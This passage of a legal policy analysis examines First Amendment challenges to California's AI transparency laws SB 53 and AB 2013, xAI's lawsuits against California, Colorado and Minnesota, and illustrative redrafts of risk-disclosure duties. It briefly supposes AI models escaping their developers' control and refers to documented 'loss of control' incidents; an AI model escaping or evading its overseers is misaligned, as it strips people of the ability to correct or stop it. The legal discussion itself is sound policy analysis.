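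He rejected the vagueness claim for similar reasons. The phrase "high-level summary" may be unclear by itself, but the list of topics explains it. xAI also claimed that the word "dataset" was unclear, but had used it without difficulty throughout its complaint.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. LawAI explains that the company wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that either limit would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with disclosure rules in other industries.

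California responded in July that the summaries are factual statements about a product. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state claimed an "important governmental interest" in transparency. It also said that xAI had not identified any particular trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That is plausible, since a competitor's engineers could learn more from a vague description than an ordinary customer would. But it is easier to test as a claim about trade secrets than as one about free speech.

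Several groups supported California in amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to a law requiring ingredient labels and argues for *Zauderer* review. It relies on *Stolfi*, the drug price case, to argue that reports required by law can be commercial speech. On burden, it cites the model and system cards that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI already publish.

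A brief from a free speech organisation may carry more weight with judges worried about censorship. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that large technology companies control access to information about their systems, and that laws which help accurate product information circulate deserve relaxed review. The requirement that the information be accurate fits a list of data sources better than a forecast.

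AI researchers and two policy organisations argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One reason is that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination", which happens when a test's questions were already in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. This argument gives California a reason for AB 2013 beyond consumer choice, and it would also apply to the test results that SB 53 requires.

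The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 raises the question because its twelve topics are only a minimum. In a case about SB 53, California could answer that the state demands information only about dangers of mass casualties or enormous damage. But that limit is based on subject matter, so citing it would also draw the judges' attention to the fact that the law is content-based.

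The court had not published a decision by November 28, and it appears not to have published one by early December. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the trial proceedings until the appeal ends.

### What a ruling would mean for SB 53's risk summaries

California would gain most if the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer*, because that would confirm that states need not show anyone was misled before requiring disclosure of facts about a product. Such a ruling would directly help California defend SB 53's requirement to disclose test scores. It would help less with the required summaries of catastrophic risk, which contain predictions as well as facts. California could argue that a summary of the developer's own assessment is a factual report of what that assessment concluded. Challengers could reply that the developer had to form the opinion before it could report it, which troubled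 the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

If a court adopted Bernal's approach, California would have a stronger justification for SB 53 but a weaker claim that the law regulates commercial speech. Bernal reasoned that buyers need the information to choose a model, but catastrophic risk falls mostly on other people. A company choosing a model to draft contracts has little commercial reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to make a pathogen, though it might care whether the model could escape the company's control. California would have to persuade the court either that customers use safety reports when choosing a model or that speech about a product's dangers is commercial even if they don't. If it succeeded, it could rely on its interest in preventing deaths, which is weightier than its interest in informing consumers.

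Transformer reports concern that even an intermediate test such as *Central Hudson* would give companies a better basis for suing and could delay legislation. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology fears that repeated requests for injunctions would make laws pause and resume unpredictably. If SB 53 were paused, a developer could release a new model without publishing its risk assessment, and even if the state later won, people would not have had that information when the model was released.

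Strict scrutiny would do the most damage, but the extent would depend on the court's reason for applying it. If the judges held that required product disclosures are not commercial speech unless they propose a sale, the risk summaries would almost certainly face strict scrutiny, and the test scores probably would too. If they relied on AB 2013's exemptions or its supposed aim of correcting bias, the ruling would barely affect SB 53, which has no similar list of favoured uses and no provision on correcting models' opinions. New York's exemption for universities would be more vulnerable to that reasoning.

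The effect outside the western states would also be limited. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial judges in California but not those in New York or Illinois. Federal judges in New York follow the Second Circuit, which decided *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), a different case against the same state attorney general. That decision applied *Zauderer* to Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury, and New York could cite it to defend the RAISE Act even if California lost.

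The Ninth Circuit could also affirm without choosing a test, for example by holding that xAI's evidence was too general under any of them. Challenges to SB 53 would then still depend on the earlier disclosure cases. Rulings for xAI on its other claims would matter less to SB 53. The law allows developers to redact trade secrets, which removes much of the argument that publication destroys their property. A vagueness ruling could help developers challenge undefined terms such as "expert-level assistance", but legislators could respond by defining them.

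A broad ruling for strict scrutiny is the least likely of these outcomes. The Ninth Circuit has recently treated drug price reports and companies' direct emissions figures as commercial speech, and a list of data sources is more like those disclosures than like a platform's views on hate speech. Rashkovich also expects courts to favour California, although he advocates for its side. Even a clear victory for the state would not settle whether the risk summaries are constitutional, because AB 2013 does not require developers to predict a catastrophe.

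### The suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI brought a broader claim against Colorado's SB 24-205. Legislators had passed the law in 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. It required developers of "high-risk" systems used in education, employment, finance, healthcare and housing to make disclosures and mitigate risks, and was due to take effect on June 30. xAI argued that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). That theory could be used to challenge the criteria that determine which models a law covers, as well as a duty to publish, so a ruling on it would have mattered more to SB 53's computing threshold than anything in *xAI v. Bonta*.

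The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, but on a different ground. It alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department also argued in its complaint that the law would distort what models produce. An equal protection claim of this kind has no obvious use against SB 53, which does not require developers to compare outcomes by race or sex.

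Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, but did not find the law unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law. Under the order, xAI would seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new law.

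Colorado then passed a replacement law that takes effect in January 2027, but sources conflict on whether it requires disclosures. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a bill that removes mandatory bias audits and disclosures, while PulseAugur's *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit* calls the new law "disclosure-only". No court appears to have ruled on whether the models are protected expression, but xAI avoided the original law's June deadline without having to prove its free speech claim.

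### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The intervention followed from an executive order of December 11, 2025, in which President Donald Trump instructed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Justice Department memo that created the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists three grounds for suing over a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, federal regulations override it, or it is "otherwise unlawful". A free speech claim would come under the third.

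Under the order, the Commerce Department was to identify state laws that may force AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. An opponent of SB 53 could easily argue that it fits that description. Commerce was also supposed to refer "onerous" laws to the task force by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In late April it had still not released a list, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by June states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

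The department came closer to the free speech question in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. xAI sued on July 27, calling the ban an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech, and the department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the trial judge denied an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, and did not discuss whether the free speech claim was likely to succeed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

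xAI appealed the same day. gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported on October 6 that the company had succeeded in blocking enforcement, which, if correct, points to a later order. Minnesota restricts what a model may produce, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, so a ruling on the merits would say more about laws that control outputs than about SB 53's duty to report on risk.

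## Would these laws survive heightened scrutiny, and could they be redrafted?

If a court accepts the relabelling argument and holds that SB 53 regulates information because of its content, California would have to justify each duty that a developer challenged. Most of the duties would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments would probably fail, but the duties to follow a safety framework and publish test results would have a real chance of surviving. New York's duties are similar enough for the same reasoning to apply.

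### Intermediate scrutiny

Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, so the dispute under *Central Hudson* would be about whether SB 53 directly advances it. A published document helps stop people from building weapons only indirectly, by letting researchers and officials notice weak safeguards and press the developer for better ones. The attorney general can also penalise a developer that breaks its own framework.

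California could make the connection more direct by relying on a second interest, informing people about AI risks. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature describes a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" and calls existing voluntary reports inconsistent. But wanting information is not by itself a good reason to compel speech, so the state would have to show what people would do with the information. In the drug price case, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Oregon's legislature had explained that buyers could use the reports to negotiate discounts. California's nearest equivalent is that legislators could use safety reports to decide whether to write further rules.

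The state must also prove that the danger is real. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), a case about accountants who solicited clients in person, the Supreme Court required evidence of actual harms that the rule would materially reduce. SB 53's findings record only a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks".

California has had firmer evidence on hacking since the 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions that prompted Newsom's September order.

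The evidence on biology is less direct. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These precautions show that the companies took the danger seriously, but not that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. California could also cite the risk assessments that SB 53 has required large developers to publish since January 2026.

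Intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive law possible. SB 53 lets developers choose their own words, redact sensitive details and reuse documents they already publish, which should be enough for most of its duties to survive. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law under this test even though a state regulation required a "narrative description and explanation" of the reasons for a price increase. A developer might therefore gain little by persuading a court to apply intermediate scrutiny but nothing stricter.

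### Strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny would require stronger evidence of danger. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the state had offered only ambiguous proof that the games caused harm.

Mark and Scher think *Holder* makes a state's task easier because the Court accepted an interest in preventing future harm. Writing in 2025, they expected biological weapons to fit that precedent but warned that some judges might find loss of control too abstract. The 2026 hacks have partly reversed this, because lawyers can now document loss of control, while much of the argument about biological weapons still depends on inference from tests. However, none of the known hacks killed dozens of people, so the state would still have to argue that smaller incidents show a risk of larger ones.

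A challenger would then point to the models SB 53 omits. Some advanced models use fewer than 10^26 operations, and the legislature found that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future. California could cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), which upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. As Mark and Scher note, the Court distinguished narrow tailoring from perfect tailoring in that case. It also allowed a state to address a problem one part at a time.

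Mark and Scher advise basing safety tests on developers' existing frameworks, to show that the rules target particular risks. SB 53 goes further by letting each developer set its own thresholds. That reduces the burden on speech but makes the law harder to defend as necessary, because a company could set a threshold so high that no model reached it.

The state's biggest difficulty would be less restrictive alternatives:

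- **Confidential reports.** SB 53 already uses them for risks from internal use. A developer would ask why the same method would not work for released models.
- **Government testing.** Officials could test released models and publish the results themselves. In *NIFLA*, the Court similarly suggested that California could run its own information campaign. But officials cannot test a model before release, or without its safeguards, unless the developer gives them access.
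- **Voluntary disclosure.** A developer could point to the frameworks that companies already publish. California would answer with its finding that not all developers report consistently.
- **Rules on conduct.** The state could require companies to secure their model weights or check the identity of some customers. Such rules might cost a company more than a report does, but they would burden its speech less.

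The duty to implement and comply with a framework would be the most likely to survive, because it mostly governs conduct. The duty to publish test results is more doubtful, though neither confidential reports nor government tests would give customers the same information before release. The duty to publish risk summaries would probably fail, because officials could learn the developer's predictions from a confidential filing. To defend publication, California would have to prove that public criticism makes companies safer in a way that private supervision does not.

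Vermont's law failed because of problems that SB 53 mostly avoids. Vermont let nearly everyone except marketers use the records, whereas SB 53 leaves developers out based on their computing power and revenue, not their message. Vermont also feared that one-sided sales pitches would persuade doctors, but it could answer those with more speech through its own teaching programme. More speech can't undo the help that a model has given to someone making a weapon.

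### What a court could strike

A developer could bring a facial challenge to SB 53, asking the court to block the law for everyone, or challenge it only as it applies to that developer. In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* by requiring courts to work out everything a law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and ask whether those substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

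California's children's design code covers online services "likely to be accessed by children". NetChoice argued that this definition was content-based and therefore made every duty in the law unconstitutional. A trial judge agreed and blocked the whole law. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the part of the injunction that rested on the definition, because NetChoice had not catalogued the activities and businesses the law regulated (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026).

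An AI developer might make the same argument about "catastrophic risk", since most of SB 53's important duties use the term. The developer would have to show how those duties apply to hacking and loss of control as well as to weapons. If only the weapons clause is content-based, its applications might not outweigh those of the other clauses.

A facial challenge to a single duty has better odds. The Ninth Circuit's March ruling left in place its 2024 injunction against the code's risk report requirement, which the court had found likely to be unconstitutional on its face. SB 53's duty to summarise risk assessments similarly requires a prediction from every large developer. Few companies qualify as large developers, so a challenger could show how the duty applies much more easily than NetChoice could for a law covering much of the internet.

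An as-applied challenge would need less evidence about other companies. The developer would show the court its own model, its assessment and the sentence it objected to writing. A win would directly excuse only that developer, but other companies could rely on the ruling as precedent.

Courts often strike down part of a statute and leave the rest in force. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the earlier appeal over California's social media law, SB 976, the Ninth Circuit accepted a facial challenge to a provision on "like" counts but rejected one to a provision on private accounts. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that the court considered the like-count provision content-based and thought the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The court severed that provision, so the provisions on feeds and private accounts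 could take effect.

SB 53 has a severability clause covering provisions and applications. California courts also ask whether the remaining text makes grammatical sense, works by itself, and is something the legislature would have enacted alone. The weapons clause could easily be severed under this test, because it is a separate item in a list and the legislature was also worried about hacking and loss of control.

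The risk summaries would be harder to remove. Section 22757.12(c)(2)(A) requires a summary of the developer's assessments, and (B) requires "the results of those assessments". If a court struck (A), the word "those" in (B) would refer to nothing. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk reports in the children's code in 2024, it also blocked the parts it could not grammatically separate from them. A court could preserve (B) by blocking (A) only where it requires predictions, but it would be better to redraft (B) so that it doesn't depend on (A).

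California's lawyers would also have to raise severability in time. In the Oregon case, PhRMA's summary judgment arguments about speech addressed only the duty to explain price increases, but the trial judge struck down the entire reporting requirement, holding that Oregon had waived severability by raising it too late. The Ninth Circuit later reversed his ruling.

### Why blocking a release is harder to defend

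SB 53 penalises a large developer that releases a model without the required report, but it does not require an official to approve the release. A law that did could face the rule against prior restraint, under which courts presume that the government may not stop speech in advance. A prior restraint can entirely prevent the audience from hearing and judging the speech, which they can still do if the penalty comes after publication.

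Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic restraint forbids a particular publication, as the government tried to do with the Pentagon Papers in 1971. The Supreme Court refused to allow it, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurrence that disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to justify a restraint. In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

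Mark and Scher believe that a licensing system for AI models, which is an administrative restraint, could survive if it included clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a content-neutral permit rule does not need all these safeguards.

A test of whether a model breaks into a practice server might count as content-neutral, but a test of its answers about pathogens probably would not. Mark and Scher compare blocking weapons instructions to banning conduct. They wrote before *Chiles*, which makes that comparison harder to defend when the instructions are words. A state could still argue that model weights are not speech and that delaying their release is not a prior restraint. That argument is weaker if the state delays release because of what the model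 might tell people.

A reporting duty can cover unconfirmed risks. But to block a release under a licensing law with Mark and Scher's safeguards, the government would need evidence about that particular model, and would need it soon enough to avoid a long delay. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom's office recommended in November would raise a similar problem for a model already in use, since an order would cut off its future answers. New York's registration rule is much less exposed to a free speech challenge, because developers disclose nothing about the model itself.

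### Four illustrative redrafts

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect disclosures to products and to what users need to know, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They also suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works. SB 53's risk summaries are the first kind.

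The wording in the last column is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

| Choice | SB 53 | Illustrative redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a listed kind of weapon | The model raises untrained people's success rate at a listed laboratory task by at least 20 percentage points over people working without AI |
| Public information | Excludes risk from information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" | Excludes harm that would have been about as likely if no foundation model had been available |
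| Risk summaries | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | For each capability test it ran, the developer states the task, date, model version, number of attempts and number of successes |
| Publication | The developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the summaries | The developer sends the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and publishes only combined figures |

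**Weapons assistance.** Suppose 40 untrained people use the model and 40 others use only books and websites. Fourteen people in the first group and four in the second complete a task with a harmless microbe:

14/40 − 4/40 = 35% − 10% = 25 percentage points

The model passes the 20-point threshold, but with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 42 points. The statute would have to specify whether the threshold applies to the measured increase or to the lower end of that range.

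An examiner could apply this test by counting completed tasks, without reading the model's answers. The redraft also removes the undefined phrase "expert-level", which would help against a vagueness challenge. Such a challenge is a real risk. In March the Ninth Circuit kept several of the children's code's restrictions blocked because they did not clearly define what they prohibited.

However, a legislature would still be choosing a topic if its list of tasks included growing a microbe but not repairing an engine, and the participants would succeed because they read and understood what the model wrote. The March ruling repeated *Reed*'s warning about defining speech by its function or purpose. California would have a better argument that it regulates effects, but a court could still find that the law distinguishes by subject matter.

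Safety protections would be much weaker. The definition would no longer cover foreseeable dangers that nobody had measured. Trials take time and money, harmless substitutes may be easier or harder to handle than real pathogens, and a trial with novices shows little about how much a model would help trained scientists.

**Public information.** The causation test does not mention information and applies equally to hacking, weapons and escape. Courts ask similar questions in ordinary injury cases, so this redraft least resembles a disguised content rule. In weapons cases, evidence of what a person could have read elsewhere would still matter, but as proof of causation. If the legislative record described the change as a way to keep regulating the same answers, a challenger could use that record against the law, as the Court used Vermont's findings.

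The redraft would cover some risks that SB 53 now excludes. For example, a model might find a dangerous method in an obscure journal and translate it for someone who would never have discovered it otherwise. SB 53 probably excludes this risk because the information was already public, but the causation test would include it because the model made the harm more likely.

The comparison must exclude other foundation models, as SB 53's exclusion does. Otherwise, two developers whose models gave the same help could each point to the other's model to avoid responsibility.

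The redraft would make the law less predictable. A developer can search a library for similar text but can't easily prove what a stranger would have done without AI. That uncertainty could lead companies to make their models refuse more questions, which would burden lawful speech even though the statute looked more neutral.

**Test results.** Limiting the summaries to tests and results would follow Sokhansanj and Arnold's first recommendation most closely. Developers would no longer have to predict what strangers might do, and the scores would resemble the emissions figures that the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require. Even Judge Bea, who partly dissented in the Oregon case, accepted duties to report plain facts such as a drug's price history and total sales revenue.

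This redraft is openly content-based, because requiring weapons test scores sets the topic of the disclosure. But the state could more easily defend that disclosure as factual commercial speech.

Readers would lose the developer's explanation of what the scores mean. Fourteen successes in 20 attempts could be alarming or trivial, depending on the task. Outside experts could interpret the scores, but they would not know everything the developer knows about the model. A company could also avoid bad scores by running fewer tests or easier ones. Legislators could fix that by requiring particular tests, but they would then be choosing the subjects themselves.

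Legislators could redraft the laws so that developers send risk summaries confidentially to an agency instead of publishing them. Judge Bernal distinguished reports to the government from direct public disclosures when he ruled on AB 2013, according to PPC Land. He read the Oregon decision as generally requiring strict scrutiny for direct public disclosures unless they are commercial speech. PhRMA (2026) objects in its petition that the Ninth Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny to "government reporting requirements". If that reading survives, confidential reporting could lower the level of scrutiny. It would also answer the argument that SB 53 is more restrictive than it needs to be.

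The change alters who reads the speech, but the state still makes the developer write about the same subjects. A developer would cite the 2024 ruling on the children's code, which also involved confidential reports, and a court would have to decide whether that ruling or the Oregon decision was the closer precedent.

Secrecy would remove much of the law's public value. Customers could not compare models, and outside researchers could not find mistakes in an assessment. The state would need its own experts to do that work. The legislature would also have to rewrite its findings, which justify SB 53 partly by the need for public trust.

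Oregon publishes only part of what drug makers report, which suggests a compromise in which an agency would publish AI test results but keep predictions confidential. But by May 2020 drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and as of the 2025 decision Oregon's agency had never released anything they had claimed as a trade secret. AI developers might make similar claims about their test methods, which would leave the public with scores that only the company and the agency could interpret.
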